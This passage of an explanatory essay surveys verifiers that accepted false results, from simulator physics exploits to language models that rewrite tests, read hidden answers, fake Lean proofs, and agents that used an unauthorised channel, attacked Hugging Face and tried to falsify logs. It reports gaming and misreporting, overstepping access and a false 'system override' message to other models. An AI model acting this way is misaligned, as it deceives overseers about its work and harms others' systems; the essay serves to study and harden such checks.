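Utz and colleagues compared several repairs. Their own method removes the finest half of the detail in each generated image, using the same mathematics as JPEG compression. They also tried random noise and a denoising network, which Porav, Musat and Newman (2019), in *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs*, had placed between the generators to strip out the pattern. For each version, they trained a separate program to find nuclei, using the generated images and reconstructed masks, then tested it on real microscope images. Hidden nuclei make bad training data because the masks mark them but the images don't show them.

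| Repair | Detections that were correct | F1 score | F1 score, stricter matching |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 74.3% | 68.6% | 43.3% |
| Removing fine detail | 94.0% | 74.0% | 67.4% |
| Denoising network | 92.3% | 74.7% | 62.4% |
| Random noise | 87.0% | 50.3% | 44.5% |

The F1 score combines the share of detections that were correct with the share of real nuclei that the program found. With noise, the results varied greatly across three runs, probably because the noise made training unstable. The denoising network left some hidden nuclei. Utz and colleagues saw no hidden nuclei after removing fine detail. This made the reconstructed masks agree with the generated images, which was enough for their purpose, but the images still didn't match the original masks.

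A different approach is to store the extra information openly. Chu and colleagues proposed adding a fourth channel to the map for it, alongside red, green and blue. Almahairi, Rajeswar and colleagues (2018) built a similar system in *Augmented CycleGAN*, where a separate code records what the translated image leaves out and the second generator receives both the image and the code.

Wu and colleagues' StegoGAN also uses a separate channel. They tested it on French aerial photographs and maps, with place names printed on the training maps. A place name has no equivalent in a photograph, so CycleGAN tends to hide it when turning a map into a photograph and back. StegoGAN instead identifies such features and passes them directly to the second generator. This also made it less likely to add made-up place names when turning photographs into maps, and its typical pixel error on that task was 22.5,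 compared with 27.0 for CycleGAN. Wu and colleagues still add faint noise to the generated photographs, because the generators could otherwise keep using a hidden pattern alongside the new channel.

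## Simulators that accepted impossible designs

CycleGAN's training correctly measured how well reconstructions matched photographs, even when the translation was wrong. In a simulator, the measurement itself can be wrong because the physics is approximate. A search can then find designs that score well only because the simulator miscalculates how they would behave.

Engineers use simulators because building and testing thousands of robots or brakes would take too long. A physics simulation often runs much faster than real time, so a search can get through many more generations. The simulator becomes a verifier when the search keeps or discards designs according to its score, which we can think of as a sum:

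S(d) = Q(d) + e(d)

Here *Q(d)* is how well design *d* would really perform, and *e(d)* is the simulator's error. An engineer who tries a few sensible designs can mostly ignore the error if it is small for designs of that kind. The error matters much more in a search because a search scores far more designs. Suppose one random design in 100,000 triggers a fault that gives a perfect score. An engineer who tests 20 designs has about a 0.02% chance of triggering it, but a search that scores a million should find it about ten times and copy the designs that trigger it.

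Some absurd designs score well even when the simulated physics is right. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures and scored them on their average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would learn to walk, but some became tall and rigid and fell over. Real towers also pick up speed when they fall, so the problem was his scoring rule, although the physics was at fault when he turned to swimming.

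### Faults in simulated physics

Sims's creatures consisted of connected blocks, with small neural networks that controlled the forces at their joints. Some of the swimmers reached unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts, according to Lehman and colleagues, whose collection also includes the next three cases. The simulator used Euler's method, which treats a part's velocity *v* and acceleration *a* as constant during each short time step *h*:

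new position = x + hv

new velocity = v + ha

Real velocity and acceleration change during the step, so every step introduces a small error. A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring shows how these errors can create energy. Its energy should stay constant, but Euler's method multiplies it at every step by

1 + h²ω²

where ω is 2π times the number of bounces per second. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a weight that bounces once per second gains about 4% in energy over that second. One that bounces ten times per second ends up with 51 times the energy it started with. Sims's creatures were more complicated than this, but they followed the same pattern. Euler's method worked well for ordinary motion, while errors could accumulate in fast motion, and twitching turned those errors into speed.

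Nick Cheney and colleagues had a related problem when they evolved soft robots made of many cells. Their simulator used larger time steps for robots with fewer cells because it estimated that these robots were more stable. The search produced robots with only a few cells, whose lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out with an upward force, and the robots used this extra energy to move quickly across the ground by vibrating. A robot's design therefore affected how accurately the simulator checked it. The researchers raised the minimum size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

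In 1997, Robert Feldt used evolutionary search to design software for stopping aircraft on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums. The software should stop the aircraft quickly without putting too much force on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. They produced forces so large that the simulator could not store the numbers, which rolled over to zero like the digits on a car's odometer.

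For example, suppose a simulator stores force as a whole number with 16 binary digits. The largest number it can store is 65,535. The next number, 65,536, is a 1 followed by 16 zeros in binary, so a simulator that keeps only the last 16 digits stores zero.

| Actual force | Stored force | Score for low stress |
|---:|---:|---|
| 2,000 | 2,000 | Good |
| 60,000 | 60,000 | Terrible |
| 65,536 | 0 | Perfect |
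| 65,600 | 64 | Nearly perfect |

A search that raised the force gradually would have got worse and worse scores until it reached the limit. Some of Feldt's earliest programs may already have exceeded it, which would explain why the suspicious scores appeared so soon.

William Punch worked with physicists to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping to find a new structure resembling the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. The search computed each arrangement's energy using the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms. It put all the atoms at the same point. Real atoms repel each other strongly at very short distances, but the model gave this arrangement a very low energy. After the physicists patched the model, the search found more low-energy arrangements that broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

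Researchers had presumably tested the model on arrangements a physicist would consider plausible. It could have been accurate for all of those and still failed on arrangements nobody would have thought to try. The patch excluded one of these failures, but the search could still find others.

### Hide-and-seek in a physics engine

Reinforcement learning has produced exploits similar to those of evolved creatures, and Dharna and colleagues take this as evidence that the problem is not specific to one search method. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known example from OpenAI, in which agents were trained to play hide-and-seek in the physics engine MuJoCo. After a preparation phase, hiders received a reward of 1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and seekers received the opposite.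 The agents learned by playing against each other, without human games to imitate or human feedback.

Hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and seekers learned to use ramps to get in. The hiders then began moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them in place. After 380 million games, seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. Baker and colleagues had expected the ramp locking to be the last stage.

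This was possible because agents could apply a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, and a box they were gripping moved with them. A real person standing on a box can't drag it across a room just by gripping it, because the box exerts an equal and opposite force on them. Baker and colleagues also mention agents that exploited inaccuracies in the physics simulation itself, but give no details.

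The rewards correctly reflected that the seekers could see the hiders in the simulated room. But Baker and colleagues wanted physically grounded behaviour, and a high reward was poor evidence of that if the strategy depended on impossible physics. The loophole went unused for hundreds of millions of games, so a long period without an exploit doesn't show that a simulator is sound. The agents may have learned to predict their opponents, but those opponents were other agents, not humans, and box surfing depended on how the simulator handled forces.

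### Lenient checks in mathematical searches

Numerical verifiers can fail in similar ways without simulating any physics. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites programs and an evaluator scores them, usually by the mathematical object each one finds, such as a function or an arrangement of points. Georgiev and colleagues observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions.

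In the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried, the score depended on integrals, or areas under curves. Computers often estimate an integral from a function's values at a limited number of points, so a function with a tall, narrow spike at each of those points would seem to have a large area even if its true area was tiny. AlphaEvolve could suggest any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the integration method to get an impossibly high score. Georgiev and colleagues then allowed only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width. The area under a step function is a sum of rectangles, which a computer can calculate without relying on sample points.

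Another check failed on a problem about graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges. Three nodes all joined to each other form a triangle. The problem asks for the smallest possible share of triangles at each share of edges, and mathematicians already knew the resulting curve. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs, each giving one point on a chart. The evaluator joined these points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. A smaller area scored better.

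But parts of the true curve bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below it. A graph can have half of all possible edges without containing any triangles, while one with two thirds must have at least 22.2% of all possible triangles. Halfway between these two points, the straight line is at 11.1%, but the true minimum is about 11.9%. AlphaEvolve, which had not been told what the problem was, spaced its graphs to cut off as much of the curve as possible and got an area smaller than the true one.

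Georgiev and colleagues replaced the straight lines with limits that followed from known facts. Removing edges cannot add triangles, so they drew a horizontal line to the left of each point. Adding edges can raise the minimum share of triangles by at most three times the added share of edges, so they drew a line with a slope of 3 to the right. The area under all these lines cannot be smaller than the area under the true curve. With only the two graphs in the example above, the halfway value would be 22.2%, which is too high, but adding suitable graphs would bring it down towards the true value. AlphaEvolve then converged on the correct solution.

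This repair was better than the patch to the carbon model because it ruled out impossibly good scores. It worked because mathematicians could prove how quickly the curve can rise. Engineers rarely have such a guarantee for a simulation of a swimming robot.

In other problems, Georgiev and colleagues added precautions:

- When looking for infinite cylinders that all touch each other, they required every contact to fall inside a cube 100 units wide. This prevented AlphaEvolve from exploiting rounding errors with nearly parallel cylinders.
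- In a problem about convex polygons, they rejected any arrangement in which two points were too close together or three were almost in line.
- For some problems about functions, they used exact fractions, which were slower but more reliable than ordinary computer arithmetic.

Reward hacking is still a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026). Before a search began, a critique agent reviewed the set-up for weaknesses that the developers had seen before. It caught common ones, but reward hacks often emerged during the search. One user reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length.

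That trick differs from placing carbon atoms at one point. As Dharna and colleagues point out, a carbon structure is only a set of coordinates, whereas a program runs on a computer and can sometimes interfere with its own evaluation. The altered list is more like the false entries that H59 wrote in Eurisko's records.

AlphaEvolve's language model learned from human text, so it is not an example of training without human models. That training probably helped it write the programs, but the errors it exploited in calculating integrals and areas had nothing to do with people. It used human language more directly in a logic puzzle in which cheap language models played three guards and the right questions could earn $110. A perfect strategy earned only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood the questions. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve eventually got the full $110 by falsely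 telling the guards that a system override required them to tell the truth, a message that would have had no effect on a program that computes areas.

### False scores and concealed facts

Feldt's brakes made the simulator record a force of zero when the real force would have been enormous. This misreported the force but did not conceal it. Anyone who examined what the software was doing could find the excessive force, just as anyone who plotted the carbon atoms could see that they were all in one place. The Avida organisms, by contrast, stopped replicating during their test, so someone watching the test would not have seen how fast they could replicate.

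The design is open to inspection, but that doesn't help a person who reads only the score. They take a perfect score to mean that the brakes are gentle, and end up with the same false belief as if someone had lied to them. The search needs no information about this person, because the simulator produces the false number and the person trusts the simulator.

Peter Krcah scored simulated creatures on jumping by measuring how far their lowest block rose from the ground. Some scores looked like an almost tenfold improvement on earlier jumps. When he watched the creatures, he found that they were tall poles with heavy tops that tipped over and swung their feet into the air instead of jumping.

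Sometimes only an expert can see what is wrong with a high-scoring solution. Marc Schoenauer used evolutionary search to infer the layout of underground rock from the echoes of explosions. The experimenters were delighted with the scores until a specialist looked at the layouts and said that nobody with even a little experience of seismic data could accept them.

Even experts may not be able to judge some designs by looking at them. One of AlphaEvolve's genuine improvements was a function with 50,000 steps, so irregular that Georgiev and colleagues found it difficult to plot. The function that got a false score on their first problem was also highly irregular. They could tell the score was impossible because mathematicians had already proved a limit on the answer. On a problem with no known limit, a false score slightly above the record might be mistaken for a discovery.

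A stricter verifier can help in these cases because the researchers still have the design and can score it again. Georgiev and colleagues first scored a set of polynomials at a limited number of points on a circle and later rechecked them at more points. A design that scored well only because of gaps between the original points would probably fail such a check, but repeating the original calculation would give the same false score.

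## Test suites passed without doing the work

A programmer can recheck a suspicious program by running it on more inputs, but this only helps if the tests are still intact. A program that runs on the same computer as its tests may be able to delete the file containing the expected answers.

### GenProg's false repairs

GenProg, which produced the empty-list program mentioned earlier, repairs faulty software by evolutionary search, scoring each version by the number of tests it passes. It works on code that people wrote, but it has no model of humans, and its only feedback on each version is the score.

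In an evaluation at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, researchers gave GenProg a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers correctly. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed every test. Lehman and colleagues describe this false repair as the easier solution. A real repair had to correct a particular fault, while any change that made the program return nothing would pass.

In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores. The researchers inspected them and found they were still broken. One program had deleted the text files when it ran, and the scoring code gave a perfect score whenever the files were missing.

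This was misreporting, because the score recorded a match that didn't exist. But it doesn't fit the functional definition of deception very well. The deletion also gave the program's competitors perfect scores, so it didn't make the search more likely to copy that program than the others.

GenProg also got around a monitor. Some altered programs never finish, so researchers on another project limited how much processor time each program could use. GenProg produced programs that slept forever. A sleeping program uses no processor time, so these programs never reached the limit. The monitor measured processor time correctly, but the researchers were using that measurement to detect stuck programs. A limit on total elapsed time would have caught them.

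Lehman and colleagues report that in all these cases, changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to real repairs. This was practical because the false repairs were obvious to anyone who looked.

A program can also win by breaking the software it competes against. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament for programs that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, could request moves on extremely distant squares. Its opponents enlarged their record of the board to fit them, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The network won many games this way without playing well.

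### Language models that rewrite their tests

Language models learn from a huge amount of human text before companies train them on coding tasks, where tests often determine the reward. GenProg could find a loophole only by chance, but a language model can read the scoring code and write a program to exploit it. Many of these models now work as agents that can run commands and edit files over many steps.

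METR, an organisation that evaluates how well AI systems can work on their own, gave models tasks in software development and AI research without asking them to cheat. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 hacked its score in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the rate was more than 43 times as high, which works out to about 30% or more. On one of those tasks, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

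METR suggests that the difference arose partly because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. This made the function easier to bypass and may also have prompted o3 to try. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the software connecting the model to the task was different.

In one task, o3 had to write a program to do a calculation quickly on a graphics chip. The scorer had already computed the correct answer for comparison, and o3's program searched for that answer and returned it. The program also disabled a step that the scorer needed to measure the running time, so it appeared almost infinitely fast. In another run, o3 changed the meaning of "equal" so that the scorer's comparison always came out true. This is the same kind of misreporting as H59's false entries in Eurisko.

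Difficulty could also affect what a model learns in training. Suppose a model hacks the tests in 2% of its attempts at every task. If it solves an easy task honestly 60% of the time, about 3% of its rewarded attempts are hacks. On a hard task that it solves honestly 1% of the time, two thirds of the rewarded attempts are hacks. Training that consisted almost entirely of such hard tasks would reinforce hacking more often than honest work.

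Several results suggest that o3 had learned a general habit of looking for such shortcuts. METR's evaluations did not reward the model, so it must have learned the behaviour in earlier training. On a task about coding contests, o3 often wrote code to read the answers even though the task contained none. METR counted this as reward hacking but acknowledges that it isn't clearly cheating.

o3 could often recognise that it was doing something wrong. METR asked it ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it reliably said that its actions were acceptable. METR contrasts this with older cases of reward hacking, in which a system had no way of knowing what its designers wanted.

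Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces results from METR, which ran the model on one task 20 times with each of several prompts. o3 planned to hack in 16 runs with the original prompt, 16 when told not to cheat, and 14 when told not to reward hack. It planned to hack in 19 runs when asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, and in 14 when the prompt presented the work as part of research on Alzheimer's disease. With only 20 runs per prompt, the differences could easily be due to chance, but the hacking clearly persisted.

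People who attempted METR's tasks were paid more for higher scores, but METR knows of only one case of a person cheating the way the models did. METR notes that people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and that a few used them.

METR may have missed many hacks. It looked for them by inspecting unusually high scores and by asking another model to review transcripts. When it tried both methods on the same set of runs from an older model, inspecting high scores caught three of the five real cases found, and the reviewing model caught four. The hacks METR did find were easy to understand because o3 usually described what it was doing in its output. It misled the scoring code without trying to hide this from anyone reading the transcript.

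### Tests that no honest program can pass

Deciding whether a clever solution counts as cheating can be hard. ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini published in 2025, avoids this problem by using tests that contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that adds two numbers, while a test requires 2 + 2 to equal 5. A program can pass only by treating that input as a special case or interfering with the test, so the share of tasks an AI system passes is also the share on which it cheated.

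*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested four models from 2026 and found that they hacked between 78% and 100% of these tasks. The paper describes this kind of special-casing as a reflex in capable coding models. On EvilGenie, another reward-hacking benchmark, the same four models hacked at most 2% of tasks. So a model that is very likely to obey a wrong test may still rarely cheat in other ways.

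Roth and colleagues built their own benchmark from Terminal Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents complete by typing commands, such as recovering a damaged database. They added a folder named "admin" that contained the reference solution and the tests, with a note describing its contents. Software recorded every time an agent opened one of these files. This method needs no person or other model to judge the transcript, but it misses any other kind of hack.

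OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of tasks when it had no instruction about them. The rate fell to 15.9% when the prompt warned that the task might contain a vulnerability and told the model to avoid it, and to zero when the prompt told it not to open solutions or tests. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate rose from 47.7% with no instruction to 59.8% with the same warning, and fell to 16.3% when the prompt explicitly told it not to read the folder.

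The rates without any instruction are hard to interpret because the note in the folder did not forbid models from reading the files there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 read a reference solution in one task, then disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without it. By contrast, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, had been told not to read the folder and considered in its reasoning whether the rule still allowed it to *run* the files.

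Whether a test should accept a working solution that was copied depends on what the test is for. According to Rogero, the software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark, and the reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known fix. Those were false acceptances only if the tests were supposed to measure whether Claude could work out the solution, rather than just whether the software worked.

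### How many tests have loopholes

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tests a model could hack if it tried, whereas the previous studies measured what models chose to do. The researchers gave three models 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents and told them to find ways to pass without doing the work. The models could not see the code that checked their answers.

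The models passed in 4,848 attempts, and another model judged 75% of these passes to be hacks. The hacks came from 409 tasks, or 22% of the total. In Terminal Bench 2.0, which companies often use to compare leading models, 47 of the 89 tasks had a confirmed exploit. Zeng and colleagues manually checked the first 49 tasks in which the judge had confirmed a hack and found no mistakes. But because they had asked the models for hacks, their figures do not indicate how often a model would cheat without being asked.

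Many of the exploits relied on checks that were too superficial:

- A task asked for a setting that would make a service wait for a disk. The agent wrote the setting as a comment, which the computer ignores, and the check found the right words.
- A program was supposed to diagnose failing disks from their recorded data. The agent's version looked at file names such as "failing_hdd" and printed a ready-made report.
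- A task asked for a program that copied a disk image. The agent's version gave the original file a second name, and the check found two identical files.

Fixing one loophole often leaves others open. In a task about setting up a virtual display, agents passed by installing empty packages with the right names, by running a fake process, and by replacing the command that reported the screen sizes.

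Zeng and colleagues therefore automated the search for loopholes. First they moved the checking code into a separate sandbox and copied only the agent's output into it, so the agent could no longer edit the checks. One model then attacked the task with full access to the checking code, and another repaired any loophole the first had used. They repeated this cycle up to 15 times. Before accepting a repair, they confirmed that earlier legitimate solutions still passed and that a model could still solve the task from the original instructions.

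The repairs were tested with stronger models than the ones that made them. The table shows how Claude Opus 5 did on 102 Terminal Bench tasks.

| Version of the tests | Passed when solving the task normally | Hacked without seeing the checking code | Hacked after reading the checking code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate sandbox | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Sandbox and repeated repairs | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

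The separate sandbox stopped more than half of the attacks by a model that had to guess how the checks worked. It barely affected a model that could read the checks, because they still had to examine files the agent had written. In one task, agents had to correct a calculation in an astronomy library. After the first repair, the attacking model disabled a function the tests used to compare numbers. The repairing model wrote a new comparison function, and the attacking model overwrote that too. Later attacks supplied invented answers for the specific test cases or made the tests stop early.

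Stricter checks can also reject honest work. When Zeng and colleagues accepted repairs without confirming that honest solutions still passed, a knowledgeable attacker's success rate fell further, to 57.5%. But Claude Opus 5 then passed only 71.2% of the time when it tried to solve the tasks normally.

Some of these repairs resemble the ones Ofria made in Avida. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, describe attacks they found while strengthening a benchmark of long coding projects. One test measured the speed of an encryption function by running it several times on the same inputs. A program that stored and reused its earlier outputs appeared to make the function 194 times faster, while the reference solution made it 38 times faster. The test now changes the inputs on every timed run.

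Repairing a test removes the reward for a particular hack. Developers could instead use a monitor to detect hacks and penalise the model for them, but METR warns that this would also reward hacks that the monitor misses. METR recommends using the monitor to find loopholes in the scoring code and then closing them, though it considers this harder.

### Current rates

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety, published a comparison of 20 models in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports further results from the same tests.

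| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be sampling error, but smaller differences may not mean much. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader than fooling a test. In one scenario, an agent supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. This breaks a rule about other people's property, but the agent could have done it without any verifier falsely accepting its work.

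How often a model cheats depends heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs in Gray Swan's scenarios, hacked at least 78% of the ImpossibleBench tasks that Roth and colleagues gave it, and hacked at most 2% of EvilGenie tasks. Calling any one of these figures the model's cheating rate would be misleading.

Most of the rates are probably too low. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a model to look for cheating in cybersecurity tests whose prompts never asked for it. The report treats its results as lower bounds because the reviewing model may miss some cases.

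It isn't clear whether more capable models hack more often. Rogero reports that ImpossibleBench found that they did, except among Anthropic's Claude models, while SpecBench, another benchmark, found the opposite. A more capable model can find more loopholes, but it can also solve more tasks without them.

### From tests to other misconduct

A habit of cheating on tests is more worrying if it spreads to other behaviour, which Anthropic investigated in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). The researchers started with a model trained on human text and gave it information about ways to cheat on coding tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training programme, choosing tasks whose tests it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, as expected.

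It also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. Rogero's summary of the results lists large increases in deception, interference with monitors and sabotage of safety research. Anthropic then trained the model with human feedback on ordinary conversations. This made it behave well in casual chats, but it still misbehaved in more complex tasks.

Preventing the model from hacking its tests also prevented the wider misconduct, and using more varied situations in the safety training helped. In a third method, inoculation prompting, researchers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still learns to hack, but does so while following instructions, and the hacking no longer leads to wider misconduct in the same way. Rogero cautions that researchers don't fully understand why this works and have found gaps in it.

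The success of inoculation prompting suggests that the spread depended on what the model associated with cheating. The tests rewarded the same hacks whether or not the prompt permitted them, so reward alone can't explain the difference. Human text often links cheating with lying and sabotage. A model that has learned this association may become more likely to lie when training rewards it for cheating, unless the prompt presents the cheating as legitimate.

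A system trained without a model of humans would lack that association and any representation of the people it might lie to. Anthropic's model had both from its earlier training, so a habit of cheating on test suites could extend to people. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers supplied the information about cheating and chose vulnerable tasks.

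In another experiment, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, trained o3 on a set of assumptions about what users and developers prefer and what the grading algorithm rewards. Rogero reports that o3 strongly favoured the grading algorithm when it conflicted with human instructions, and that this preference grew as training progressed. o3 had information about both, so a failure to understand what people wanted does not explain its choice.

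The research organisation Transluce looked for misconduct towards people in transcripts of coding agents working with real users. It checked whether agents lied about having completed a task or weakened the process for reviewing their work. According to Rogero, it found high rates of both, with severe cases in nearly 2% of the transcripts. This doesn't establish that test hacking caused the lies, since a model could have learned to exaggerate its success from human feedback or human text.

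Some false reports are honest mistakes rather than attempts to mislead, though the user gets the same false information either way. In the long coding projects that Zeng, Liu and Lin studied, failing agents often stopped early and reported success because they had checked their work only against their own expectations.

Cheating can also spread between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told them that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94% cheated.

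Rejecting a cheat did little to stop agents from copying it. Most did so even when the record labelled the cheat as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. The effect carried over when Vaid gave agents a different problem with an empty record. Of those that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. Copying a teammate's method of passing a test doesn't require a model of humans, so cheating could also spread among agents that had never learned about people.

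In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were looking for a general way to fool or tamper with the automated scorer. They seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many also investigated how to falsify or delete records of their actions, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check whether they had solved the task in the intended way.

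## Proof checkers that accepted invalid proofs

A proof checker examines every step of a proof, so it should accept incorrect work much less often than a test suite does. Even so, checkers have accepted invalid proofs from models trained to write proofs, mainly because of weaknesses in the software around the checker. In 2026, people using AI also found bugs in the checker itself.

### From a problem to a verified proof

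Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, with software that checks them. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) lists the four-colour theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem among the results that now have formal proofs.

Several conditions must hold before a "verified" mark means that somebody has solved a problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces the path from an informal problem to a reported score. The table divides this path into five layers.

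| Layer | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Informal problem | Poses a question in ordinary mathematical language | The claim is ambiguous or false |
| Formal statement | Expresses the problem in Lean | It leaves out a condition or means something else |
| Frontend | Turns the author's short commands into a complete proof | It reports success without a finished proof |
| Kernel | Checks every step of the complete proof | A bug lets an invalid step through |
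| Reporting script | Reads Lean's output and records a pass or a fail | It counts a proof of a different statement |

Lean's design relies heavily on its kernel, a fairly small program. If the frontend makes a mistake while building a proof, the kernel should reject the result, so bugs in most of Lean should not cause a false theorem to pass.

The kernel guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement, given the definitions and axioms in use. If a file contains an axiom that 0 equals 1, the kernel will correctly accept any theorem that follows from it. Lean also has a placeholder, written "sorry", that authors can use in place of a proof they plan to fill in later. Lean normally warns when a proof depends on one, but a script that ignores the warning could count the theorem as proved.

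A Lean file can also run programs while Lean compiles it. Mathematicians use this to create their own notation and automate tedious steps, but it lets a file interfere with its own checking. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post by two specialists identified only as Max and Thomas, points out that a file can even change what the command for stating a theorem does.

The Lean community built a tool called comparator to check proofs from untrusted sources. Comparator compiles the submitted file in a sandbox and exports the finished proof as plain data, which cannot run code. It then compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement and allows only a short list of axioms.

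### LongCat-Flash-Prover and the text around a theorem

The Chinese company Meituan used reinforcement learning to train a large language model to write Lean proofs. A major part of the reward was whether Lean accepted the proof. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, Wang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that the share of proofs passing the checks surged around the 80th training step, and that when they investigated, they found the model had learned to cheat.

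The checks confirmed that the file compiled and that the theorem still had its original wording. The model could edit everything else in the file, because a valid proof may need extra definitions and intermediate results. But the meaning of a theorem depends on the definitions around it, so the model could change what it had to prove without changing the theorem's wording.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a problem from the 2025 Putnam competition for university students. A non-empty set of positive whole numbers has the property that whenever it contains a number *n*, it also contains every positive divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ. The task is to prove that the set contains all positive whole numbers.

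One kind of fake proof redefines "divides" so that every number divides every other. The set then has to contain everything, and the proof takes a few lines. If the file defines the year separately, another kind changes it from 2025 to 15, which makes the difference zero, and every positive number divides zero. In both cases, the kernel checks the proof correctly, but the theorem is not the intended one.

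The researchers found nine patterns of cheating. Some, like these, changed definitions. Others added false axioms or made Lean stop processing the file before it reached the theorem. To catch them, the researchers wrote a stricter check that analysed the structure of the whole file and compared it with the original problem. They then resumed training from step 80 with this check in the reward.

One experiment compared the cheating version of the model from step 100 with the repaired version from step 96 on 1,024 problems from the training set.

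| | Cheating model | Repaired model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Compiled in Lean | 1,003 | 715 |
| Also kept the theorem's wording | 999 | 702 |
| Also passed the stricter check | 286 | 499 |
| Share of accepted proofs that were valid | 28.6% | 71.1% |

The last row divides the number of proofs that passed the stricter check by the number that passed both old checks. The cheating model produced 213 fewer valid proofs than the other model, even though its pass rate on the old checks was far higher (97.6% against 68.6%). The check on the theorem's wording removed only four of the cheating model's proofs, so almost all of the cheating that mattered was in the surrounding text.

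The repaired model still produced 203 proofs that passed the old checks but failed the new, stricter one. Training had resumed at about the point where cheating began to rise sharply, so the model may already have learned some of the tricks, and 16 more steps might not have been enough to remove them. The figures also depend on the stricter check's accuracy. It looks for known kinds of tampering, so it could miss a new kind, and it might reject a legitimate proof that uses an unusual definition.

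This is a clear case of functional deception. The fake proofs surged during training because the checks accepted them. None of the tricks depended on what a person would think of the proof, although the model had learned from human text, including conversations, which presumably helped it write Lean. A person reading the file would often have seen immediately that it redefined division.

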